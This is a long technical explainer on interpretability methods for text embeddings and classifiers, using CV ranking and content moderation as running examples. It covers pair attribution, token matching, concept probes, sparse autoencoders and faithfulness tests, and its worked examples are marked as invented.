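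Long texts are a bigger obstacle. For a CV and a job post of average length in Yu and colleagues' recruiting data, the table would have 713,088 entries. In the toolkit paper, Opitz and colleagues call pair attribution infeasible for long texts without further adaptation. Adding up the entries by phrase or CV section keeps the total the same and makes the table readable, but doesn't reduce the computation.

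### Reading one table for two people

Suppose the CV and the advert score 0.60, and the company adds up the credits by phrase. The numbers are invented.

| CV phrase | "experience in" | "street lighting" | "maintenance" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "installation of" | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| "public lighting networks" | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

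The applicant reads along the rows to see how much each part of the CV contributed to the score. Nearly all of the score comes from "public lighting networks". "Installation of" contributed a slightly negative amount, because its mismatch with "maintenance" outweighed two small matches. The recruiter reads down the columns to see how well the CV matched each part of the advert. "Street lighting" scored well, but "maintenance" scored only 0.04. That low score reflects the wording of the CV, and the applicant may well have repaired lights without writing it down.

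An explanation of the CV alone would leave out most of this. In the exact version, the row totals equal the credits that integrated gradients would give the CV's words with the advert held fixed. The applicant would see the total of −0.01 for "installation of" but not the −0.08 included in that total.

These credits don't predict the effect of an edit, just as the per-token shares of a pooled embedding don't, so the company still has to rerun the encoder to measure it. Möller and colleagues also acknowledge that their credits show which pairs matter but not why. The −0.08 could mean that the encoder separates two kinds of work, or that its training data rarely paired them.

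An explanation that shows the applicant only the few strongest matches can leave out the many small mismatches that held the score down. In Möller and colleagues' tests on 1,000 sentence pairs, the largest 5% of credits added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of the credits to get the standard deviation below 5%.

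XPlainSim shortens the tables differently, because its developers found the values in the raw tables too uniform to interpret easily. One option keeps a pair only if each word is the other's strongest match. Another treats the table as a transport problem and keeps the links in the optimal solution. In the toolkit paper, Opitz and colleagues compared the remaining links with human word alignments for English sentences and their translations into ten languages. The best encoder scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false links, while lining up the words in order scored 0.25. The links are plausible because they agree fairly well with human judgement, but they no longer have credits that add up to the score, so the company should also keep the full table.

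### Comparing two candidates

The applicant came 60th and probably wants to know why someone else came 20th. A table for one CV isn't enough to explain this, because a score of 0.60 could be the highest or the lowest of the 200. But every CV is scored against the same advert, so the company can compare the column totals across candidates.

| | "experience in" | "street lighting" | "maintenance" | Score |
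|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant (60th) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Candidate in 20th place | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Difference | −0.03 | +0.12 | −0.21 | −0.12 |

In this invented case, the applicant matched "street lighting" better but lost the place because of a weaker match on "maintenance". The differences add up to the full 0.12 gap.

This comparison is also much cheaper than a full table. In the exact version, the total for advert phrase j and a CV with embedding c is c · vⱼ, where the vector vⱼ depends only on the advert. For two CVs the difference is

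(c₁ − c₂) · vⱼ.

The company calculates vⱼ once and multiplies it by embeddings it has already stored. It can also replace the rival's embedding with the average of the 20 shortlisted candidates' embeddings, which reveals less about any one of them.

The comparison covers only the part of the ranking that comes from the embeddings. If the system merges the embedding ranking with a keyword ranking, as Yashwant and colleagues' system does, the applicant may have lost the place because of the keyword ranking, so the explanation needs to include both ranks.

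### Matching sets of token vectors

If a system pools its token vectors by averaging, the dot product of the two embeddings is the average over all pairs of tokens:

c · a = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · yⱼ,

where the CV has n tokens and the advert has m. Every pair counts equally, including thousands that have nothing to do with each other. Set matching skips the pooling and keeps only the best matches.

Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, do this for search. Their system stores a vector for every token of every document. For each token vector qᵢ in the query, it finds the most similar vector dⱼ in the document, and adds up the results:

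S = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ.

Suppose the advert is the query, and the best matches for its words in the CV are "public" for "street" (0.6), "lighting" for "lighting" (0.9) and "installation" for "maintenance" (0.5). The score is the sum of these three matches, 2.0, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Parts of the CV that match nothing in the advert don't lower the score.

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed for judging machine translations, matches in both directions. Its recall is the average best match over the reference text, here the advert: 2.0 / 3 = 0.67. Its precision is the average best match over the other text. If "networks" has a best match of 0.4, the four main words of the CV phrase average (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.60. The final score combines the two:

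F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.63.

Precision is lower for an applicant whose CV also covers unrelated jobs, so an employer that uses this score has to explain which direction of comparison it chose.

Zhang and colleagues also found that raw scores fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. They measure the average score b of random sentence pairs and rescale each score R to (R − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.60. The ranking stays the same, and a score of zero now means that two texts are no more alike than a random pair is on average. A company could rescale cosine similarity the same way.

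The matches are less transparent than they look. Opitz and colleagues warn in their survey that context mixing affects these token vectors too, so "installation" may match "maintenance" because of something elsewhere in the CV. ColBERT also fills short queries up to a fixed length with blank tokens, and the encoder gives each blank a vector that counts towards the sum. Khattab and Zaharia found this padding essential to the system's performance, but it means part of the score comes from matches that correspond to no word in the query. ColBERT cuts off queries that exceed the fixed length, so an employer that used a long advert would have to check which requirements the system processed.

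These explanations describe a decision only if the system ranks by set matching. If a company ranks applicants by pooled embeddings but shows an applicant a ColBERT match, the explanation describes a different model from the one that produced the ranking.

### Dividing the embedding into named aspects

In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) retrain an encoder so that blocks of its embedding have fixed meanings. Their system, S3BERT, has embeddings of 384 numbers. It assigns 16 numbers to each of 15 aspects of meaning, such as negation, named entities and quantifiers ("two", "all"), and leaves the other 144 unassigned.

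The training signal comes from Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that turns a sentence into a graph of events, participants and relations. Opitz and Frank collected 1.5 million sentence pairs, had a parser draw the graphs, and measured how well each pair's graphs agreed on every aspect. Write Mₖ for the agreement on aspect k, and Fₖ and F′ₖ for the two sentences' blocks. Training lowers the average over k of

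[Mₖ − βₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ)]²,

where βₖ is a learned scale. A second term penalises any change in the overall cosine from that of the original encoder. Without this second term, the rank correlation with human similarity ratings fell to 0.517. With it, S3BERT reached 0.837, slightly above the original encoder's 0.831.

The table gives rank correlations for four aspects and the unnamed block. The first column of figures shows how well the cosine between the original encoder's whole embeddings tracks agreement between the graphs, and the second shows the same for S3BERT's named block. The last column shows how closely each block's cosine tracks S3BERT's overall score on a standard set of rated sentence pairs.

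| Block | Whole embedding and graphs | Named block and graphs | Block and overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Named entities | −0.14 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Quantifiers | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Concepts | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Unnamed | | | 0.99 |

The named blocks capture things that the original cosine almost ignored, although 0.33 is a weak basis for labelling a block "negation". The last column is more worrying for anyone explaining a decision, because the unnamed block correlates almost perfectly with the overall score. This doesn't prove that the block determines the score, but a company can check by calculating each block's exact share of the cosine. The overall dot product is the sum of the blocks' dot products, so each share is a block's dot product divided by the lengths of the two full embeddings. An applicant should see every share, including the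 unnamed block's, because the cosine within a block can be very low even though the block hardly affects the result.

XPlainSim lets users replace the graph measures with their own, so a recruitment firm could try to train blocks for skills, licences or seniority. Embeddings made of yes/no questions give each individual dimension a meaning.

Opitz and Frank also compared the graphs directly, which makes the whole comparison traceable. But the best graph measure had a correlation of only 0.639 with the human ratings, and parsing 1,000 pairs took 31 minutes, while the encoder took about a second.

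### What encoders match

When applied to many text pairs, these methods suggest that encoders rely heavily on matching content words. Vasileiou and Eberle ran BiLRP on 1,379 sentence pairs and found that it attributed much of the similarity scores to pairs of nouns and to nouns paired with verbs. In biomedical texts, the word pairs that contributed most to high scores included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". The encoders were also less accurate on sentence pairs that people rated as dissimilar. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that word matching works for similar texts but fails when a low score depends on something subtler, such as a negation.

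In the toolkit paper, Opitz and colleagues found that an encoder trained for search had learned to disregard common function words. For words on the stop-word list of NLTK, a standard software library for language processing, 97.6% of the credits were within 0.05 of zero. Credits for other words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. Ignoring "the" and "of" is sensible, but NLTK's English list also contains "no" and "not", and the study doesn't give separate figures for them.

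### Negation

A CV might state that the applicant has no licence for electrical work. If the job advert asks for one, a word matcher will pair "licence" with "licence" and raise the score. Pair attribution would correctly show that match, but a recruiter who saw only the highlighted pair would probably conclude that the applicant has the licence.

The clearest measurement comes from Opitz and Frank's test on 2,500 pairs of similar sentences. The −0.02 in the table means that the original encoder's cosine carried almost no information about whether two sentences negated the same things. Both the original encoder and S3BERT gave moderately high overall scores to "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese", but S3BERT's negation block gave −0.30, which at least alerts a reader to the conflict.

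Papers from 2025 still report that encoders handle negation poorly. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) includes a small check of the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5, comparing a correct answer with its own negation, a language model's conclusion and other sentences. Only the language model's conclusion scored closer to the correct answer than the negation did. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls the weakness "negation blindness" and proposes an added component to reduce it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of the same weakness, in which negating a sentence changed the cosine less than adding "very well". This single sentence is weak evidence about the newest encoders, which may behave differently.

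Encoders register negation to some extent. In one example, the encoder correctly linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. In another, the word "poorly" received negative credit because it reversed the meaning. This credit appeared in the middle layers but largely disappeared when Möller and colleagues credited the final token vectors, where 95% of all credits were positive. An explanation based on the last layer can therefore hide a mismatch that the encoder detected.

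Part of the problem may be what people use encoders for. In the toolkit paper, Opitz and colleagues compared human ratings of similarity with human ratings of relatedness. Differences in negation helped to predict the similarity ratings but mattered less for relatedness. Someone searching for documents about licences may want both the sentence that affirms and the one that denies, so a high score is reasonable there, but not when the score is used to judge whether a person is qualified.

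Fine-tuning can help encoders represent negation and hedging. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders on groups of three sentences, written by a large language model, that contrast negated and hedged statements with plain ones. The variety of these examples mattered more than their number.

An employer can test its system with three versions of the same CV: one stating that the applicant holds the licence, one stating that they don't, and one that doesn't mention it. If the second version ranks above the third, the system rewards applicants for naming a qualification they lack. The employer would then do better to ask about the licence on the application form and use the answer as a separate filter.

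## Finding concepts in an embedding

Submitting three versions of a CV shows how a system treats one licence, but someone has to think of the test and write the texts. An auditor who can read the stored embeddings could instead look for "holds a licence" in the vectors of all 200 applicants at once. By the rotation argument, this property need not correspond to any single coordinate, but it can still correspond to a direction in the space, because directions rotate with the embeddings.

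### Probes and concept directions

To find a direction for maintenance experience, the auditor takes a few thousand old CVs, marks each 1 if the applicant has such experience and 0 if not, and trains a probe on the embeddings:

p = σ(v · c + b).

The formula is the same as for the classifier that predicts interview invitations, but the target is now a property of the text. The vector v, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction for maintenance, and v · c measures how far a CV lies along that direction.

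Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), many researchers believe a linear probe reveals features that the original model uses, and worry that a more complex probe may find features the model doesn't use. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that a large probe may "learn the task" itself. Given enough weights and examples, it could compute years of experience from scattered dates that the encoder never combined.

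A linear probe avoids most of that problem, but its accuracy shows only that the information is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this line of work to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued a great deal of information in the activations of language models. They caution that it is still important to ask what one can conclude from its presence.

### Whether the system uses the property

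Suppose an embedding had two numbers, and the second measured maintenance experience exactly. A probe for maintenance experience would always be right. But if the classifier's weights were (3, 0), the second number would be multiplied by zero, so maintenance experience would not affect anyone's chance of an interview.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures use by taking a small step from the embedding in the direction v and recording how the output changes:

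S = lim (ε→0) [h(c + εv) − h(c)] / ε = ∇h(c) · v.

Here h is the system's output, usually the score before its conversion to a probability, and ∇h(c) lists the slopes of h with respect to the embedding. For a linear classifier, S is w · v, which is the same for every applicant. In the two-number example, S is (3, 0) · (0, 1) = 0. If the system ranks applicants by dot product with an advert a, S is a · v, so the same direction can matter for one job and not for another.

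The auditor can also remove the direction altogether, replacing c with c − (v · c)v. The linear classifier's score then falls by exactly

(v · c)(w · v).

The first factor, v · c, is how far this CV lies along the direction, and the second is how strongly the classifier responds to that direction. If they are 0.4 and 1.5, the direction contributes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the score. If the average CV has a v · c of 0.3, the direction contributes only (0.4 − 0.3) × 1.5 = 0.15 more to this applicant's score than to the average CV's, which is the more useful figure to report.

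TCAV summarizes the slopes for a group of texts as one number, the share of texts for which S is positive. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets values near 1, 0.5 and 0 as mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence, respectively. The share is of little use to someone auditing a linear classifier, because the slope is the same for every text and the share can only be 0 or 1, however weak the effect. *CEBaB* (2022), which adapts the method to text classifiers, keeps the size of each slope instead of counting signs.

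### How a concept direction can mislead

Two concepts can have similar directions in the embedding, a problem that *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls entanglement. If CVs that mention maintenance also tend to be longer, moving an embedding towards "maintenance" also moves it partly towards "long CV", and the auditor may attribute the effect to the wrong concept. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the two groups of CVs so that they match in length and occupation.

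A less obvious error is that a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one an embedding moves in when the concept changes. The weights are those that best separate the two groups, so they must also cancel out unrelated variation. Suppose maintenance experience t adds to the first number of an embedding, while unrelated variation n affects both numbers equally, so that c = (t + n, n). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first and recovers t exactly, which gives a direction of (1, −1)/√2. But adding maintenance experience to a CV moves its embedding along (1, 0). For a classifier with weights (1, 2), the probe's direction gives a slope of −0.71 and the true direction a slope of +1. An auditor using the probe's direction would conclude that the classifier penalises maintenance experience when it rewards it.

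*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found this kind of failure in image models. Directions fitted in the usual way, from the boundary between two groups, could produce arbitrary TCAV scores, including a negative score for a concept whose true influence was positive. Directions based on how the concept actually shifts the activations gave the right sign. In the example above, subtracting the average embedding of CVs without maintenance from the average of those with it gives the correct direction, (1, 0). An auditor can calculate both directions and distrust the result if they disagree.

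A different sample of CVs gives a slightly different direction, so the auditor should refit the direction on many samples. The auditor should also compare its scores with those of directions fitted to random groups of CVs, to check whether chance could explain them.

### Concept directions in life2vec

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues applied this method to people's life histories in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a text in which each entry in the Danish labour and health registers from 2008 to 2015, such as a salary payment or a diagnosis, is a short sentence in an artificial language. An encoder turns the whole sequence into a person-summary of 280 numbers, and a small network uses it to predict whether the person will die within four years. The mortality data covered 2.3 million people aged 35 to 55. On a scale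 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41 and the best of the simpler models scored 0.37.

Savcisens and colleagues looked for concept directions among the person-summaries as follows:

1. They chose a concept, such as having a particular diagnosis, and computed summaries for 3,000 people who fitted it and 5,000 who did not.
2. They trained 1,000 logistic regressions on resampled versions of these groups, which gave 1,000 slightly different directions.
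3. For 10,000 other people, they calculated the slope of the model's output with respect to the summary.
4. They took the dot product of every slope with every direction and averaged the results.
5. They repeated the procedure for groups chosen at random and tested whether the real concept's scores differed from these.

Moving towards "manager" or "high income" shifted the model's prediction towards survival, while moving towards "male", "skilled worker" or "has a mental health diagnosis" shifted it towards death. The paper's main text treats the scores as lying between 0 and 1, but its appendix defines them as average dot products, so the comparison with random groups is easier to interpret than the size of any score.

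These results describe the model and don't establish what causes death. Savcisens and colleagues offer them as a starting point for causal studies. The directions for management and income may also overlap, since managers tend to earn more.

Each concept direction also applies only to the version of the model it was fitted on. Savcisens and colleagues stress that the person-summaries depend on the task and would look drastically different if the model predicted where someone will move. A company that fine-tunes its encoder therefore has to refit its concept directions.

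The life2vec team also checked whether the embeddings of single events were stable. They trained three copies of the model on different parts of the data and compared the distances between events, because rotating an embedding space doesn't change those distances. The distances agreed far better than chance. The model had also arranged 100 income levels in the correct order in the embedding space, although it received them as arbitrary symbols. Statistics Denmark, which holds the data, forbids using such a model for automated decisions about individuals. The team calls life2vec a research prototype that would need an audit before any practical use.

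### Mappings that predict nonsense

Some researchers train a model to predict a whole list of human-readable features from an embedding, rather than fitting one direction at a time. If the model predicts the features accurately, they take this as evidence that the embedding contains them. *Prediction is not Explanation*, by Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, tests that inference.

They tried to predict the features in three published lists from BERT's bottom-layer embeddings of single words. The McRae list describes 541 concrete nouns with 2,526 features, such as "bird" for "raven". The Buchanan list covers 4,436 words and 3,981 features. The Binder list rates about 535 words on 62 scales, such as brightness. A standard linear method and a small neural network performed almost equally well. The researchers then replaced the real features with various substitutes.

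| What the linear method had to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| The real features, given the list itself as input | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Features reassigned to words at random | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in length between word and feature name | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers in every cell | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

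The McRae and Buchanan scores combine how many of the top ten predictions are right with how many of the true features those predictions include. The Binder score is a rank correlation. The second row shows that the method does poorly on the first two lists even with perfect information, partly because 67% of the McRae features belong to only one word, so no method can learn them from other words.

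Replacing real ratings of brightness, taste and so on with letter counts lowered the score only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71. This is probably because the names of the features have the same length for every word, so a mapping can do well by learning the typical value of each feature and mostly ignoring the word. In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues gave the McRae nouns false categories, so that a raven might be classed as a fruit or a musical instrument, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

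These methods could not predict purely random numbers, and the substitutes they could predict kept some structure, so it would be too strong to conclude that they can predict any set of numbers. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same figures, describes the randomly reassigned features as scoring nearly as well as the real ones, but they scored 0.10, well short of the real features' 0.25. The researchers interpret the mappings as recovering which words are neighbours. When they measured this directly on the Binder list, the real ratings scored 0.56, the word lengths 0.30 and random numbers 0.19.

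The experiments covered single words, and two of the three lists offered only about 540 words to learn from, with 2,526 features to predict in one and 62 in the other. A yes/no probe trained on several thousand CVs is an easier problem, so the result is a reason to add controls rather than to give up probes. An auditor should run three:

1. Shuffle the labels among the CVs, keeping the number of 1s the same, then retrain and retest the probe. Repeat this many times to see what scores chance produces.
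2. Train the probe on a meaningless property that has some pattern to it, such as whether the applicant's surname has more letters than the job title.
3. Predict the property without the embedding, by always giving the commonest answer or by using only the length of the CV.

Suppose the maintenance probe is right for 88% of CVs, and 80% of applicants have no maintenance experience. Always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time, so the embedding adds eight percentage points of accuracy.

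### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only concepts that someone thought to label. If a ranker favours CVs with a certain kind of bullet point, probably nobody has trained a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the embeddings alone, without labels, and produces a long list of candidate features that people or language models label afterwards.

It has two steps. The first turns the embedding c into a much longer list z, and the second tries to rebuild the embedding from it:

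z = ReLU(Wₑc + bₑ) and ĉ = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers

‖c − ĉ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the error of reconstruction and the second, the sum of the entries of z, penalises using many features at once. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero.

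The idea behind the design is that a collection of CVs covers thousands of topics, while any one CV covers only a few. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives typical sizes. It trained a sparse autoencoder on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences to rewrite each 1,024-number embedding from the encoder E5-large-v2 as 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. The reconstructions missed less than 8% of the variation in the embeddings.

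Each feature j has its own direction dⱼ, a column of W_d. The dot product of a CV with an advert therefore splits exactly:

a · c = a · b_d + Σⱼ zⱼ (a · dⱼ) + a · (c − ĉ).

For the lighting CV, a score of 0.60 might consist of a constant 0.20, 0.22 from a feature labelled "public lighting", 0.10 from "electrical installation", 0.03 from the other active features and 0.05 from the last term, which is the part of the score the features don't explain. A company should report this last term for each applicant, because an average error below 8% is a poor guide to the error in any one dot product, and 0.05 could be the whole difference between two candidates' scores.

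To label a feature, researchers typically show a language model texts that activate it strongly and texts that don't, and ask it what the first group has in common. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten phrases of each kind. A second step tests the label by having a language model predict, from the label alone, which new texts will activate the feature.

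The features can be faulty. Barez and colleagues describe several known problems, including dead features, which never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. They also discuss absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some texts because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a "licence" feature might not activate for electricians because an "electrician's licence" feature does.

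### Explaining search results with features

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, applied the method to SimLM, a search encoder. Their study is the closest of these to a CV ranker. They trained autoencoders on the embeddings of 8.8 million passages, with 32 times as many features as the embeddings have dimensions, then searched with the reconstructions in place of the original embeddings.

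The search kept 80% of its original score for placing a correct answer near the top when each passage had 32 active features, and 90% when each had 128. But the features were harder to interpret with 128. A language model asked to spot the one passage out of ten that didn't activate a feature succeeded 85.9% of the time with 32 active features and 76.4% with 128. An employer faces the same choice between features that are easier to interpret and features that explain more of the score.

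Park and colleagues also tested whether people could use the labels. Annotators saw the labels of one passage's active features and had to pick that passage out of ten. They succeeded 94.3% of the time, but the task was fairly easy because the other nine passages were random. In a harder task, annotators saw a query and two passages with their features, and predicted which passage the encoder would rank higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They could also read the passages, so some of that accuracy may reflect their own sense of relevance.

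A company can avoid the unexplained term by ranking with the features directly. Park and colleagues built a search system that does this. On their main test it scored 0.368, compared with 0.411 for the original encoder and 0.183 for a standard keyword search.

### Features for auditors and classifiers

The remaining systems apply autoencoders to the token vectors inside a language model instead of to a finished embedding. Jiang and colleagues run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, record 65,536 features for every token, and keep each feature's highest value. These values form a new, readable embedding of the document. It doesn't explain an existing encoder, but it lets an auditor search a large collection for patterns.

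The toolkit can compare two sets of texts. Used on responses to the same prompts, it showed that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Using language models to look for such differences directly cost two to eight times as much and turned up smaller ones. An auditor could use the toolkit to compare shortlisted and rejected CVs. It can also find features that occur together. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the combinations, while a language model given the same texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. In real internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion.

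In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) look for features connected with a classifier's mistakes. Their tool SAEfarer, developed at the financial company Capital One, takes all the texts that activate a feature and counts how the classifier labelled them. A developer can then find, for example, the feature that most often accompanies technology articles the classifier mistook for business news. Ranking features in the same way could show which ones accompany threats that a moderation filter misses.

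Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent half an hour using the tool on a news classifier. They found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the features. One said that the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Others wanted to see whole articles, because a short extract did not always show why a feature had activated. The study had only five users and did not measure their performance on a task, so it is evidence about usability and not about whether the explanations are correct.

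Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and use the features to make the decision. Their detectors judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, which some organisations now do with job applications. They took features from four layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B and had another model label them. That second model then used each label to predict how strongly new documents would activate the feature. They kept only features whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation above 0.7, and trained a logistic regression on those.

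The table shows the percentage of AI texts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human ones.

| Detector | Texts like the training data | Less familiar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 98.9 | 53.2 |
| Labelled features from that detector | 96.7 | 49.1 |
| Labelled features from the original language model | 81.4 | 89.2 |
| Older method based on grammar and style | 36.2 | 33.6 |

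The labelled features nearly match the detector they came from, though the gap is wider on some other sets of unfamiliar texts. This gap matters to an applicant because an employer that wants few false accusations has to operate at these low error rates. More surprisingly, features from the language model before it was fine-tuned for detection (third row) did much better on unfamiliar texts.

Dugan and colleagues then checked whether the features explain the decisions. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one labelled feature at a time, and compared the change in score with the importance the classifier gave that feature. For peer reviews of scientific papers, the rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81, and removing a feature changed the score in the expected direction for at least 89% of features. For general texts, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.62, and in the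 worst case the score changed in the wrong direction for about 40% of features. An applicant given an explanation as unreliable as those for general texts could easily be told that a phrase counted against them when it had helped.

Readable features can also show when a detector relies on shortcuts. One feature, for double colons after bold headings, appeared in 11 human peer reviews and over 54,000 reviews written by GPT-4o. An auditor who sees this can decide whether it is fair to judge a person by such a quirk.

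### The dispute over usefulness

If these features correspond to real concepts, they should make concepts easier to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared probes trained on autoencoder features with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, trained on the same model's raw activations.

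To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries every method and picks the one that does best on validation data. They measured whether adding the autoencoder to the researcher's options improved the final result. With plenty of data, the researcher would have picked the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it made the average result slightly worse. Adding it did not improve the average result when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare. When some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, plain logistic regression did better than the autoencoder in a direct comparison.

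Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept these findings but dispute what follows from them. In all of the tasks, the researcher already knows the concept, so a method that works from the full activations has an advantage, because a reconstruction loses some of the information. They argue that autoencoders are useful for finding concepts nobody has specified. Their examples include a study that asked which concepts predict clicks on news headlines and found that expressions of surprise were one. A probe cannot answer such a question because it needs a concept to start from.

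The distinction is sound, but the evidence on each side covers fewer cases than the argument does. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token's activations from two language models, not pooled text embeddings, and did not study rankings. Their results also bear on discovery, because autoencoders at first seemed to help them find misleading patterns and bad labels in datasets, but simpler methods then found the same things.

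Peng and colleagues base their argument mainly on two studies, one of them led by Rajiv Movva, who also co-wrote the reply. The toolkit by Jiang and colleagues provides better evidence because it recovered patterns the researchers had planted. None of this work tested whether a discovered feature explains why a system rejected a particular person.

The AI-text detectors are an uncertain counterexample. They apply features to a known concept and beat a neural detector on unfamiliar texts, but this advantage may come from leaving the language model unchanged rather than from the autoencoder. The published comparison doesn't test this, because it leaves out a plain logistic regression on the original language model's activations, the baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues found hard to beat.

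### Choosing a method and checking the labels

A probe is the better choice for an auditor who can name the property. Testing whether the ranking responds to gaps in employment, for example, takes a few thousand labelled CVs, one direction in the embedding and the controls above, and an autoencoder would probably give a less accurate answer. An autoencoder is more useful when the auditor has no particular property in mind and wants to find out what distinguishes shortlisted CVs from rejected ones.

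The second kind of search produces many false leads. With 12,288 features and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about 600 would appear to differ between the two groups by chance. The auditor should treat each difference as a hypothesis and test the promising ones on new CVs. Once the concept has a name, the auditor can measure it with a probe and edit the CVs to see whether it affects the ranking.

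A feature's label is also a hypothesis, usually written by a language model that saw only a few examples. Dugan and colleagues found that labels tend to be too broad. If a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", but the data never contain "Tom" anywhere else, the label will read "the word Tom" and will pass the validation test perfectly. In an informal check, about half of the labels they examined had this fault to some degree. Several signs suggest that a label is wrong:

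- **It fails on new texts.** The auditor writes sentences that fit the label in unusual settings, along with near misses such as "no maintenance experience", and the feature activates on the wrong ones.
- **It fits only the strongest examples.** Texts that activate the feature weakly have nothing to do with the label, though they may make up most of the cases in which it affects a score.
- **The extract doesn't activate the feature on its own.** SAEfarer's users met this problem when they copied an extract into the tool's test box. The feature was responding to something elsewhere in the text.
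- **The feature is active in a large share of texts.** Park and colleagues found that very common features tend to be abstract and harder to interpret.
- **Removing the concept has the wrong effect.** The auditor deletes every mention of lighting from a CV, and the "public lighting" feature stays active or the score moves the opposite way.
- **The feature disappears after retraining.** If a second autoencoder, trained on the same embeddings from a different random start, has nothing similar, the first may have divided up the space in an arbitrary way.

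## Checking that an explanation is true to the model and useful to people

An auditor can test a feature's label because the label implies which texts should activate the feature. Other explanations are testable too. If a platform tells a poster that three words caused a post to be removed, the post should score much lower without them. An explanation should first be faithful to the model, because one that misdescribes the model is of little use to anyone. But a faithful explanation can still change whenever the company retrains its model, or fail to help readers notice mistakes.

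### Deleting words

Suppose a moderation filter removes posts with a threat probability above 0.50, and an attribution method ranks three words of a 40-word post highest. The platform runs the filter on two altered versions of the post. The results are hypothetical.

| Text | Threat probability |
|---|---|
| Full post | 0.90 |
| Without the three words | 0.35 |
| Only the three words | 0.80 |

Deleting the words lowers the output by 0.55, enough to keep the post up, so the filter seems to have relied on them. Keeping only those words lowers it by 0.10, so they nearly reproduce the result by themselves. Researchers call the first difference comprehensiveness, which should be large for a faithful attribution, and the second sufficiency, which should be small.

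Neither figure means much without a comparison. If deleting any three words lowered the output to about 0.40, the attribution would be almost uninformative. The platform should therefore repeat both tests with many random sets of three words.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran a version of this test by deleting tokens in order of importance and recording the percentage they had to delete before the label changed. For film reviews classified with BERT, the figure was 10% with SHAP, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with plain gradients and 58% in random order. For short financial headlines, it was 60% with SHAP and 72% in random order. A method that finds the decisive words in one kind of text may do little better than chance in another, so a platform has to test it on its own filter and posts.

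As with LIME, texts with missing words may give misleading results, because the filter wasn't trained on such texts. Zafar and colleagues replaced each deleted token with a marker for an unknown word. An output of 0.35 could mean that the filter relied on the three words, or that it responds unpredictably to these markers. The output of 0.80 is also doubtful, because three isolated words don't resemble a normal post. Zafar and colleagues cite evidence that neural models can remain highly confident when most of their input is removed.

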